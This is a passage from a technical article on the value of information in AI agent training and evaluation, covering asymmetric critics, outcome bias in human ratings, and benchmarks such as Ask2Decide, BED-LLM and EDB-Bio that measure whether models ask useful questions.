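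The approximation can still work when the waiting action with the smallest penalty also provides information. In the tiger problem, the only alternative to opening a door is listening, so QMDP listens until it is at least 90% sure which door is safe. It reaches that threshold at a margin of two observations, the same margin the best policy uses. If it could also stand still for a penalty smaller than listening's penalty of 1, it would do that instead of listening. Spaan notes that QMDP is very effective in some domains but fails in those that need repeated information gathering.

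In one small domain he describes, the agent begins in one of two states that look the same. Taking a certain action twice returns it to its starting state, but along the way it sees a sign that distinguishes the two states. It then knows which of its other actions leads to the reward and which to a penalty. The two moves change only what the agent knows, which makes them very hard to plan using methods based on a fully visible state.

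### Critics that see the hidden state

Developers who train agents in simulation sometimes give a judge the hidden state. In actor-critic training, a model called the critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation, and those estimates guide the agent's updates. The finished agent runs without the critic, so the critic can use information that the agent will never have. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, examined the effect of using a critic that receives only the state.

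The state doesn't include what the agent has learned. A corrupt backup is equally corrupt before and after a check. A critic given only the state of the backup therefore can't credit an agent for checking, because it must give the same score to an agent that has found the corruption and is about to postpone the migration as to one that hasn't looked and is about to migrate.

Baisero and Amato prove that, for an agent with memory, the value of a state on its own is generally not well defined, because it depends on which histories led to that state, and the probabilities of those histories aren't fixed unless the time step is specified. They also prove that even where the value is well defined, averaging it over the agent's belief generally gives the wrong answer. Two histories can leave the agent with the same belief but lead it to act differently, and then the same average can't be right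 for both.

Their remedy is to give the critic the agent's history h as well as the state s. The history determines what the agent will do next, and the state determines how the world will respond. They prove that these values average out correctly:

V(h) = Σₛ p(s | h) V(h, s).

In the database example, if the backup is valid, it passes the quick test and the agent migrates, for 10 − 1 = 9. If it is corrupt, the test misses the corruption one time in five and the agent loses 100, for an average of −20 − 1 = −21. Weighting these by the belief gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−21) = 6, the correct score. The idle step gets −0.1 in both states, because the agent still doesn't know whether to migrate and postpones. So a judge that knows whether the backup is valid can still score the steps correctly on average, if it predicts what the agent will do without knowing.

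Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight simulated navigation tasks that require an agent to gather information and remember it, with 20 runs per setting. In the two "Heaven-Hell" tasks, an agent reaches a fork with a reward one way and a penalty the other, and can learn which is which only by first visiting a "priest" elsewhere. Only agents trained with the combined critic learned to solve these tasks. The state-only critic was competitive on one of the eight tasks. On the others, its agents failed, settled on worse behaviour, or collapsed after making progress. At the fork, the state-only critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, while the combined critic gave a higher value after the visit.

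These tasks were small and the critics were not language models, but the argument about what a state leaves out applies to any judge. Baisero and Amato also argue that the mathematics would be the same if the critic received a state drawn at random from the agent's belief instead of the true state. To score a step, a judge therefore needs to know the possible answers and how likely each one is, but not which one is correct.

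### Foresight and hindsight

A foresight score uses only what was knowable before the observation, while a hindsight score also uses the result or the correct answer. Hindsight makes some judgements easier, since a judge that knows the answer can more easily see that a search led towards it. This is part of the case for the critic in *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which marks searches as good or bad.

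Hindsight is least reliable for checks that guard against rare disasters. If the chance of a corrupt backup drops from 10% to 5%, migrating without a check is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the agent would migrate by default. With the perfect check it would average 9.5, so the check is worth 5. Subtracting 4 for running the check leaves a gain of 1, so the agent should run it.

In 95% of cases, though, the check finds a valid backup and the agent does what it would have done anyway. A judge that scores the realised gain minus the cost gives those checks −4. It gives the other 5% +96, because they prevent a loss of 100. The scores average 0.95 × (−4) + 0.05 × 96 = 1, which is the correct net value, but a judge looking at one transcript will nearly always see a check that cost 4 and didn't change the agent's action. If the judge's scale stops at +10, the average falls to −3.3, and checking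 wrongly appears worse than not checking.

A judge can also make the opposite error and overrate an action because its result is interesting. If an owner lookup returns a surprising name, the judge may mistake it for a useful discovery, even though the lookup had no bearing on the migration.

### What human raters reward

Reward models often learn from human ratings, and people's judgements of decisions have known biases. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles, including how each one turned out. In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The operation succeeded in some versions, and the man died in others. Participants rated the thinking as better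 and the decision-maker as more competent when the outcome was good.

Outcomes are often fair evidence about a decision, because a good outcome may show that the decision-maker knew something the rater didn't. The design ruled out this justification, since participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should count agreed that they shouldn't. The first study had only 20 participants, who each rated 15 cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it online with 692 people, showing different outcomes to different people so that nobody could compare them directly, and found the bias again.

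In the example above, an agent that migrates without checking will have a good outcome 95% of the time. Raters with this bias would tend to praise the agent, and a reward model fitted to their ratings would learn to score it highly.

People also value information that can't change what they do. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, studied this with invented diseases. A patient has an 80% chance of "globoma" and otherwise has "popitis" or "flapemia". Each disease has a treatment that doesn't work on the others. A scan is always positive for popitis and always negative for flapemia, and for globoma either result is equally likely. Globoma remains the most likely disease after either result, so the doctor would give the same treatment and the scan is worth 0, although its EIG is 0.2 bits if the two rarer diseases are equally likely. Many participants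 still thought the scan was worth doing.

Neither set of experiments used AI transcripts, so they show which kinds of error to look for in human labels but not how large those errors would be. There is little reason to expect the errors to cancel, because they affect different actions. Outcome bias lowers the score of a useful backup check that finds nothing wrong, and information bias raises the score of a useless owner lookup. An agent trained on these scores would skip the backup check and keep looking up the owner.

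### When averaging hindsight recovers the expected value

Hindsight labels can train an accurate judge even if no single label is right, because VoI is an expectation and the average of many realised gains approaches it. If developers train a judge to predict a step's realised net gain G from what the agent could see beforehand, minimising squared error, the best possible prediction is the average of G over all cases that look the same to the agent. In the rare-failure example, that average is 1, although no single label is 1. Baisero and Amato's theorem supports the same argument for critics that see the hidden state. The argument holds only under several conditions.

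One condition is that the judge must not see the result when it predicts. If it does, it can tell the −4 cases from the +96 cases and will predict those values separately instead of their average. A language model that is given the correct answer and asked to judge one search has this problem, unless a later process averages its verdicts.

The labels must also record how much the step helped, in the units used to value the decision's outcomes. If the judge gives 1 to a step that improved the outcome and 0 otherwise, the backup check averages 0.05, while a spell-check of the migration report that fixes a trivial error half the time averages 0.5. Averaging recovers the expected value of whatever the label measures, which here is only how often the step helped.

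A reward from Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, illustrates the same point with a more careful label. They train search agents partly on

r = log p(correct answer | retrieved evidence) − log p(correct answer | no evidence),

where p is the model's own probability for answers that mean the same as the correct one. They preferred this to rewarding the fall in entropy, which can be positive when a model becomes confident of a wrong answer. The reward is a hindsight score, since it requires the correct answer. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, its average is exactly the EIG about the answer. For the rare-failure check, the reward in bits would be 0.07 when the backup is valid and 4.3 when it is corrupt, for an average of 0.29, which equals the EIG. Averaging has done its job, but it has recovered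 EIG and not VoI.

The cases must also occur in realistic proportions. If every backup in the training tasks is valid, every label is −4 and averaging won't reveal the risk. If developers build the tasks from past incidents and half the backups are corrupt, the average label is 46, and the agent learns to check far too often.

Even with the right proportions, rare events need a lot of data. A batch of 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing no corrupt backup. The realised net gain has a standard deviation of about 22, so estimating its average of 1 to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 1,900 cases. Those cases also have to look alike to the agent, which is hard to arrange when every task is different. The labels also go out of date, because the value of a check depends on how the agent uses the result, and training changes how the agent uses it.

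Finally, the training method must preserve the averages. GRPO, described earlier, compares several attempts at the same question and divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All the attempts in a group face the same backup. Suppose half of them check first and half migrate at once, with a reward equal to the payoff minus costs. If the backup is valid, the checkers get 6 and the others get 10, so the mean is 8, the standard deviation is 2 and the checkers' advantage is −1. If it is corrupt, the checkers get −4 and the others −100, so the mean is −52, the standard deviation is 48 and the checkers' advantage is +1. After the division, preventing a loss of 100 counts for no more than saving 4. Over many backups the checkers' advantage averages 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.9, so the agent learns to stop checking, even though every reward was correct and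 checking was the better policy. Without the division, the same rewards would give checking an average advantage of +0.5.

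## Do models' scores and choices track the value of information?

To test whether a model tracks the value of information, researchers need a value to compare with its scores or choices, and in most tasks nobody can calculate one. Some researchers therefore use planning tasks in which a program can compute how much each missing fact matters. Others let an agent ask its question and then measure how much its work improved. In both kinds of study, what models ask about or rate highly is only weakly related to what helps. But measured improvement depends a lot on luck, so even an excellent judge could look poor in the second kind of study.

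### Facts with a computed value

The most direct test is Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks that Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Questions to Decisions*. In each task, an agent has to make a plan, such as a set of delivery routes or a schedule of nurses' shifts. It starts with a request and a set of records, but an operator knows several facts that are missing from the records. The agent can question the operator and run optimisation software before it submits a plan. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

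A program computes how much each hidden fact matters. Let θ₀ be the problem without the fact and θ₁ the problem with it. The loss ℓ(x; θ) of a plan x is 0 if x is the best possible plan for problem θ, and 1 if x breaks a constraint. Otherwise it is the fraction by which x falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of not knowing the fact is

Δ = minₓ max{ℓ(x; θ₀), ℓ(x; θ₁)}.

Each plan has two possible losses, and the program finds the plan whose larger loss is smallest. Δ is that loss.

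In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return, but the operator knows it must be back by 10:00. The best plan for an 11:40 deadline has a loss of 1 if the deadline is 10:00. The best plan for a 10:00 deadline covers 35.3% more distance than necessary if the deadline is 11:40. The second plan is safer, so Δ is 0.353.

If one plan is best whether or not a fact holds, Δ is zero. The tasks include "twins", zero-regret facts with the same form as a fact that matters. In the ride task, the operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but this doesn't change the best plan. Even a fact that changes the result can have zero regret. In a candy-blending task, correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same.

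Regret also depends on what else the agent knows, so Tang and colleagues compute it for an agent that knows only the records and again for one that knows every other hidden fact. Between the first case and the second, regret falls from 0.353 to 0.007 for vehicle 1's deadline and rises from 0 to 0.141 for a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. In Chen and Waggoner's terms, the deadline behaves like a substitute for the other facts and the ride limit like a complement. The deadline matters more at the start of the task and the ride limit matters more near the end, so no fixed ranking of the two questions is right throughout.

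### How regret differs from expected value

Regret uses no probabilities, while VoI depends on them. Suppose the agent gives the fact a probability p. If it learns whether the fact holds, it can choose the best plan and lose nothing. The VoI is therefore the smallest average loss it could achieve without asking:

VoI = minₓ [(1 − p) ℓ(x; θ₀) + p ℓ(x; θ₁)].

For vehicle 1's deadline, this is the smaller of p and 0.353 × (1 − p). If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance of an early deadline, it would plan for 11:40, and the question would be worth 0.01. If it thinks there is a 50% chance, it would plan for 10:00, and the question would be worth about 0.18. The regret is 0.353 in both cases.

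VoI can't exceed regret, because a plan's average loss can't exceed the worse of its two losses. But an improbable fact can have a high regret and a tiny VoI, so ranking the facts by regret may give a different order from ranking them by VoI.

The division between twins and facts that matter doesn't have this problem. If Δ is zero, one plan is best either way, so the VoI is zero at every probability. If Δ is positive, every plan risks some loss, so the VoI is positive whenever the agent is unsure.

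However, this reasoning covers only two possibilities, which for most facts are what the records contain and what the operator knows. Before the agent asks when vehicle 2 must return, it doesn't know that the answer will be 10:40, and an answer of 9:00 might have changed the plan. Regret measures the value of learning the actual answer, but the agent has to estimate the VoI of asking, which averages over all the answers it considers possible. An ideal agent could therefore have a good reason to ask about a twin.

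### What the agents asked

Tang and colleagues tested four models. The table shows the percentage of facts that each of the three most active models learned before submitting its first plan. Of the 43 tasks, 17 are large.

| Model | Facts that matter, all tasks | Twins, all tasks | Facts that matter, large tasks | Twins, large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
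| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |

The models learned the facts that matter only slightly more often than they learned the twins, and on the large tasks the difference disappeared. The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing and learned 3% of the facts that matter. Operators sometimes volunteer facts, so Tang and colleagues did a second count, limited to facts that a question had targeted. The results were similar, with gaps of 5 to 12 points across all tasks and at most 4 points, in either direction, on the large ones. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on each large task, so a lack of questions wasn't the problem there.

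The models missed many facts that matter. An ideal agent might also have asked about some twins, but that doesn't explain these misses. The operator could send up to 15 messages and questions had no penalty, so an agent had no reason to stop while a useful question remained. On the easiest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped after an average of 3.3 questions. Its average loss was 0.18, compared with 0.00 when it received every fact at the start. Across all tasks, between 58% and 98% of the models' first plans broke a constraint. With every fact supplied, 5% to 28% did.

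An agent whose first plan failed could revise it up to twice. For the three more active models, average losses fell from between 0.60 and 0.82 on the first plan to between 0.42 and 0.45 on the final one. A reward based on the final plan would therefore be nearly the same for an agent that asked good questions and one that guessed and waited for a correction.

The researchers ran each model only once per task, and the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol is 42–63% for facts that matter and 30–53% for twins. The four models tested did not include the strongest available. In the main tests the operator was a language model, though Tang and colleagues had calibrated it on 79 sessions with 19 people. The calibration made a difference after a wrong plan, when people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, while an ordinary simulated operator did so in only 7%.

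Ask2Decide also tests which questions agents choose to ask. Choosing a question is harder than scoring one that someone else has written, because a model may recognise a good question that it failed to think of.

### Relevance ratings and exam results

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, tested whether a model's ratings of questions matched their benefit. In their system, QUEST, a language model reads a textbook chapter and writes one question about each section. Another model supplies the answers. A simulated student then takes the chapter's exam, using only these questions and answers as study material. The utility of a question q is

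u = ½ (s_q − s_none) + ½ (s_all − s_without q),

where each s is the exam score with the study material in its subscript. The first half is what the question adds alone, and the second is what the student loses if it is removed from the full set. Averaging the two gives some credit to questions that help only in combination.

A model also rated each question's salience, meaning its relevance to the chapter, from 1 to 5. Salience correlated only weakly with utility (0.097). A second measure, which Lee and colleagues call expected information gain, had a correlation with utility of −0.022, not distinguishable from zero.

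The salience result is partly due to wording, because salience was rated relative to the chapter while utility was measured on the exam. "What are the 'Twelve Principles of Green Chemistry'?" had low salience but high utility, because knowing the list happened to help with that exam. A question about what happens to an atom's charge when it gains or loses electrons had high salience but little utility. Most questions also had high salience ratings, which left little variation to correlate with utility.

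The information measure is a crude stand-in for EIG. Lee and colleagues took the entropy of the model's prediction for its next token (a word or part of one) and compared it with the entropy after the model had seen the first token of the correct answer. The result depends heavily on how predictable the answer's wording is. It also uses only the correct answer, whereas EIG averages over all possible answers. The measure's average was negative in several subjects, which is impossible for true EIG. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence about EIG. In addition, gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played every role, and a current model might rate questions better.

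The utility scores seem to reflect real usefulness. Eight volunteers studied sections of the textbooks, answered exam problems and rated how useful the generated questions had been. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.321 with utility and −0.007 with salience. When Lee and colleagues trained the question writer on high-utility questions, the simulated student's average exam score was 55.1, compared with 46.5 for the best prompting-only method. Training on the most salient questions raised salience but did not bring the same improvement in exam scores.

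### Questions for doctors

A much larger set of ratings comes from medical record-keeping. In Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, a model drafts a clinical note or a list of diagnosis codes from the transcript of a doctor's appointment. It then asks a short question, receives an answer of at most five words from a simulated doctor, and updates the draft. The researchers measured how closely the draft matched a reference version before and after each update. The difference between the two measurements is the question's realised gain.

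They did this for 21,309 questions about real appointments. The average gain was 1.6 points for notes, scored by the percentage of reference facts they contained, and 5.5 points for diagnosis codes, scored by a standard accuracy measure. Claude Opus 4.6 then acted as a judge and scored each question from 0 to 5 on five rubrics. These had the following correlations with realised gain:

| Feature of the question | Correlation with realised gain |
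|---|---|
| Difficulty for the doctor | 0.072 |
| Redundancy with the current draft | −0.054 |
| Criticality | 0.052 |
| Answerability from the appointment | 0.023 |
| Specificity | 0.005 |

Criticality is the closest of these to VoI because it measures how much harm leaving the gap in the record would cause. With so many questions, a correlation of 0.052 is clearly different from zero, but it accounts for only 0.3% of the variation in gains.

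Cohen and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.164, for the simulated doctor's confidence in the answer. The doctor's instructions set confidence at 1 if the reference facts contain the answer and at 0 if there is no answer to give. Because this confidence describes the answer, a judge deciding whether to ask the question doesn't have it yet.

Two features of the design probably lowered the correlations for questions. The model that wrote them was told to ask the single most useful question or none at all, so the judge saw only preselected questions. Useful and useless questions would have been easier to tell apart in an unselected set. The researchers also combined notes and codes, although the same feature of a question can matter differently for each. Simple questions with one-fact answers produced almost all the gain for notes, while codes also needed harder questions that asked the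 doctor to choose between several options.

Using the same model in several roles could also have raised the correlations, because a model may favour its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts, asked the questions, played the doctor, scored the questions and helped evaluate the notes, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

About 9% of the questions made the draft worse. In 39% of these cases, the model asked about something the draft or transcript had already settled, which was the most common fault in the questions. The most common problem with the answers, at 40%, was that they added no new information but the model rewrote the draft anyway. In one published example, from a separate, deliberately degraded transcript, the model asked for the dose of a blood pressure drug and was told "No information on this". It still updated the note, and the note's completeness fell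 from 63.9% to 61.1%.

An ideal agent would have ignored that answer and lost nothing. The question was reasonable, but the model's use of the answer caused harm. A judge that looks only at the question's wording would miss that harm.

### How high can the correlation go?

The low correlations in the clinical study could mean that the judge was poor, or that nobody could have predicted the gains. To separate these explanations, let G be a step's realised gain and E its expected gain, given everything the judge could know beforehand. Then

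G = E + N,

where N is luck. It averages zero whatever the judge knew. A perfect judge would give each step the score E. Since luck has no correlation with E, the perfect judge's correlation with realised gain is

corr(E, G) = SD(E) / SD(G),

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If expected gains have a standard deviation of 1 and realised gains have a standard deviation of 5, even a perfect judge has a correlation of only 0.2.

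The highest correlation a judge can reach is much lower when the steps include checks like the rare-failure backup check from the previous section. That check's realised net gain was −4 in 95% of cases and +96 in the rest, for an average of 1. Suppose half the steps a judge scores are checks like this and the other half are useless lookups that always lose 1. A perfect judge scores every check 1 and every lookup −1, so it always ranks them correctly. But its scores' correlation with realised net gain is only about 0.065, slightly below the highest figure for any feature of the question in the clinical study.

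For an imperfect judge with score J, based on the same information, the formula becomes

corr(J, G) = corr(J, E) × SD(E) / SD(G).

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives corr(J, E), the correlation between the judge's scores and expected gain. An observed correlation of 0.05 implies a corr(J, E) of 0.25 if the ceiling is 0.2, and 0.77 if the ceiling is 0.065. If the scores and gains are jointly normal, picking the highest-scoring of several steps achieves, on average, a fraction corr(J, E) of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would achieve. The judge would therefore achieve a quarter of the possible improvement in the first case and about three quarters in the second.

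The clinical correlations can't distinguish these possibilities without an estimate of the ceiling. Estimating it requires many cases that look the same before the question is asked but have different answers. Repeating one appointment with the same hidden facts isn't enough, because that averages out only the randomness in the models' responses. Selecting questions in advance lowers the ceiling because it reduces the variation in expected gain.

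If a judge predicts gains in actual units, a better test is to check whether the steps it scores at 3, for example, gain 3 on average. Luck in individual results means this test needs more data, but it doesn't lower the score a perfect judge can get. A rubric from 0 to 5 has no units, but researchers can still check whether average gains rise with each point.

The ceiling also doesn't apply to a judge that has seen the answer, because some of what was luck beforehand is now known. It doesn't apply to Ask2Decide either, where a program computes the regrets without using realised gains. Luck in the outcomes therefore can't explain why the agents in Ask2Decide learned so many twins and missed so many facts that matter. This makes Ask2Decide better evidence of a real weakness than the clinical correlations, even though its regrets are not exactly VoI.

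### Do models agree about what is worth knowing?

Researchers can compare one model's judgements with another's even when nobody can calculate a step's value. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) does this for interviews, where an agent may not know in advance what decision the information will serve. In its example, a recruiter cares far more about whether a candidate would relocate than whether they prefer coffee to tea, though either answer can give one bit of information.

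De Lima and Yang gave 11 open-weight models a short argument and an objective, and asked whether the argument offered information worth pursuing. The score was the probability the model gave to "Yes". Each model scored 142 arguments against 71 objectives. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their scores was between 0.20 and 0.60, but Phi-4-mini's correlations with the other models were only 0.09 to 0.22.

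For example, one argument was that a multi-party system could make it harder to reach a majority. All the models gave this argument a high score when the topic was whether to adopt a multi-party system. When the topic was whether to oppose collectivism, the largest Llama model still gave it 1.00, while all three Qwen models gave it 0.00.

Disagreement between two models limits how accurate they can both be. If two judges each have a correlation of at least ρ with the true value, their correlation with each other must be at least 2ρ² − 1. So if two models have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, at least one has a correlation of no more than 0.77 with the true value. Both could still be fairly good, but if they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each has a correlation of about 0.45 with the true value. These calculations assume there is one true value, and an open-ended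 interview may not have one until someone specifies what the information is for.

One part of the study comes closer to testing VoI, because repeating a question whose answer is already known has no value for any decision. In simulated interviews, a model repeatedly picked which of seven views to ask a participant about. De Lima and Yang examined the scores for views closely resembling ones the participant had already confirmed. When the instructions stated that repeated information was less valuable, showing the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the interview history lowered its average score for these views from 0.823 to 0.257. Without that statement, the score hardly changed, from 0.899 to 0.887. The 7-billion-parameter version didn't discount repetition even with the statement.

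The views were similar but not identical, so asking about them may have had a little value. Still, the models had the information needed to detect repetition and mostly didn't use it unless the prompt told them to. Developers who use a model to judge searches may need to state such obvious requirements in its instructions and check that it follows them. All 11 models were open-weight with at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger models may need less help.

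### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal is a plan for gathering information on a larger scale, so choosing between two proposals means implicitly ranking two information-seeking actions. Such actions may take months, and their value is very hard to calculate.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

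The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the uncertainty is roughly ten points either way, so only Fable 5 was above chance, and only narrowly. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared a prompt, but there were only 18 such pairs. A judge of search queries could make a similar mistake by rewarding a query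 for matching the user's wording when its result wouldn't change the answer.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, not VoI. The top score was for a proposal comparable to a full-time AI safety researcher's. The experts did not have to estimate what decision the results would improve, by how much or at what cost. The benchmark also doesn't include results from carrying out the proposals. Before discussion and filtering, the experts' agreement was 53%, close to chance. A model that estimated each project's value perfectly might still score badly on TASTE if the experts were wrong.

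Other tests of "research taste" have the same limitation. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine learning papers. Models often preferred a different direction from the authors, and tended to favour scaling up or generalising the work. Different models shared some of these preferences, so agreement between models isn't good evidence that they are right.

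*IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how well models anticipate the research that people later pursue, and cautioned that a close match doesn't imply higher quality. It also compared AI proposals that didn't match later human work with human papers that the models had failed to anticipate. Experts who didn't know the source of each idea judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. This suggests that where the models' choices differed from people's, they were in some respects worse.

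## Is it better to ask a model for a verdict or to calculate from its predictions?

A developer can use the same model in two ways to choose an agent's next step. The developer can ask for a verdict, such as which of ten questions would be most informative, or ask what might be true and what answer each question would probably get, then have a program calculate EIG or VoI from the replies. Most of the models in the previous section gave verdicts. In experiments comparing the two, calculation usually leads to better questions, but its estimates are a less reliable guide to when to stop.

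### One turn of twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the guesser already knows that the answer is a mammal. A program can choose the next question by calculation. It first prompts the model for animals that fit the answers so far. The model lists dog, cow, horse, dolphin and bat, and the program treats these five hypotheses as equally likely. It then prompts the model for candidate questions. For each question and each animal, it has the model estimate how likely a "yes" would be if that animal were the answer.

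| Question | Dog | Cow | Horse | Dolphin | Bat | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy given the animal | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it domesticated? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Is it a farm animal? | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Does it live in the sea? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Is it beautiful? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

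The program calculates each question's EIG as

EIG(x) ≈ H(p̄ₓ) − (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙₓ),

where N is the number of hypotheses, pₙₓ is the probability of a "yes" to question x if hypothesis n is true, p̄ₓ is the average of those probabilities, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. For "Is it a farm animal?", the average probability is 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Some of that uncertainty would remain even if the program knew the animal, because some dogs live on farms and others don't. The dog contributes 1 bit and the other animals contribute none, for an average of 0.2, which leaves an EIG of 0.8 bits.

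The program asks whether the animal is domesticated, because that question has the highest EIG. If the answer is yes, it removes the dolphin and the bat, asks the model for more animals that fit both answers, and repeats the process.

A program that looked only at the entropy of the answer would wrongly rank "Is it beautiful?" above "Is it domesticated?". The model can't predict the answer to the first question for any animal, so hearing it would reveal nothing. Answer entropy is high for ambiguous questions because it counts all uncertainty about the answer, including uncertainty that has nothing to do with the hypotheses.

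*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. An agent that wants to learn a user's taste in films could ask about their favourite ice cream. The answer is hard to predict but unrelated to films. Several earlier systems overvalued such questions because they assumed that each hypothesis fully determines the answer. Subtracting the second term corrects this and needs no extra model calls, since both terms use the same predictions.

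### The same model, asked and calculated

Choudhury and colleagues' system, BED-LLM, follows these steps with about 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions per turn, so it needs about 225 predictions to choose one question. They tested it with six language models on animals, celebrities and miscellaneous things, with 100 targets in each category. They also tested versions that changed one part of the method. These are the average success rates across the 18 combinations of model and category:

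| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ask the model for the next question | 30% |
| Ask it to reason first, then ask a question | 40% |
| Generate candidates, then ask the model to pick the most informative | 39% |
| Generate candidates, then pick by answer entropy | 58% |
| Full EIG, without checking the hypotheses | 27% |
| Full EIG, with checked hypotheses (BED-LLM) | 71% |

The method in the third row is the closest to a learned judge. The model received candidates produced in the same way as BED-LLM's and only had to pick the best one, yet its success rate was 32 points lower. The candidates alone therefore explain little of BED-LLM's advantage.

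The fifth row shows that calculation can also do worse than a simple verdict. Language models often list hypotheses that contradict what they have been told. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the person was male but still proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. BED-LLM catches such errors by checking each hypothesis against the earlier answers. For example, it prompts the model for the probability of a "yes" to "Is the person male?" if the person were Rosa Parks, and it rejects any hypothesis that gives the actual answer a probability below 0.2. The model can identify Rosa Parks as wrong when it considers her alone, even though it listed her. Without this check, the program calculated which question would best distinguish between wrong hypotheses.

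The program could also use the model to predict how likely each animal would be after a "yes", instead of how likely a "yes" would be for each animal. Both methods would give the same EIG if the model's probabilities were consistent with each other, but language models' probabilities are not, and the reversed version averaged only 42%. Choudhury and colleagues argue that a model's predictions represent its uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer much better than its uncertainty about every possible animal.

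All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and another language model answered the questions, so the advantage may not be the same size for current models with human users. The advantage was smaller when the agent had to learn a simulated user's taste in films from five multiple-choice questions. In that task, choosing questions by answer entropy was no better than asking the model directly. In a separate test, Hartmann and colleagues reimplemented BED-LLM with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did better than their own trained model at identifying plants but worse than the ordinary model at identifying animals.

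### Choosing biology experiments

Real experiments are harder to choose than questions about animals, because their results are noisy and take expertise to interpret. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from about 96,000 biological hypotheses that researchers had already tested. A hypothesis might be, for example, that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The hypotheses come from drug experiments, gene-editing screens and genetic studies of human populations. A model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and outputs the probability that the hypothesis is supported.

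GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses fairly well. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they assigned the higher probability to the supported one about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively. But the probabilities themselves were poor, and neither model had a significantly lower average squared error than a forecaster who always said 50%.

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to state accurate probabilities, using rewards that fall as the squared error rises. The trained versions, called Ibis0, were much better calibrated.

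To test whether better probabilities lead to better choices, the researchers gave each method a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments with hidden results. The calculation considers two results for each experiment: one that supports the narrow hypothesis the experiment itself tests, and one that doesn't. A separate trained model writes an example of each, and Ibis0 revises its probability for the main hypothesis after reading it. If p is the current probability of the main hypothesis, q is the probability of a supporting result, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the revised probabilities, then

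EIG ≈ H(p) − q H(p⁺) − (1 − q) H(p⁻).

For example, if p = 0.5, q = 0.4, p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the experiment's EIG is about 0.18 bits. Calculating the EIG of each experiment takes three calls to Ibis0 and two to the model that writes results, so comparing all 16 takes 80 calls.

The first experiment chosen with this calculation reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average. When the researchers replaced the invented results with real ones from the training data, the reduction was 0.131 bits. Models prompted to choose an experiment directly reduced uncertainty by at most 0.062 bits, and random choice reduced it by 0.023.

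When asked simply to choose an experiment, Ibis0 did no better than the other prompted models, despite its better calibration. A program that calculated from Ibis0's predictions made much better choices. A model can therefore make useful predictions without using them well in its verdicts. The comparison is a little unfair to verdicts, though, because Ibis0 was trained only to state probabilities, not to choose experiments.

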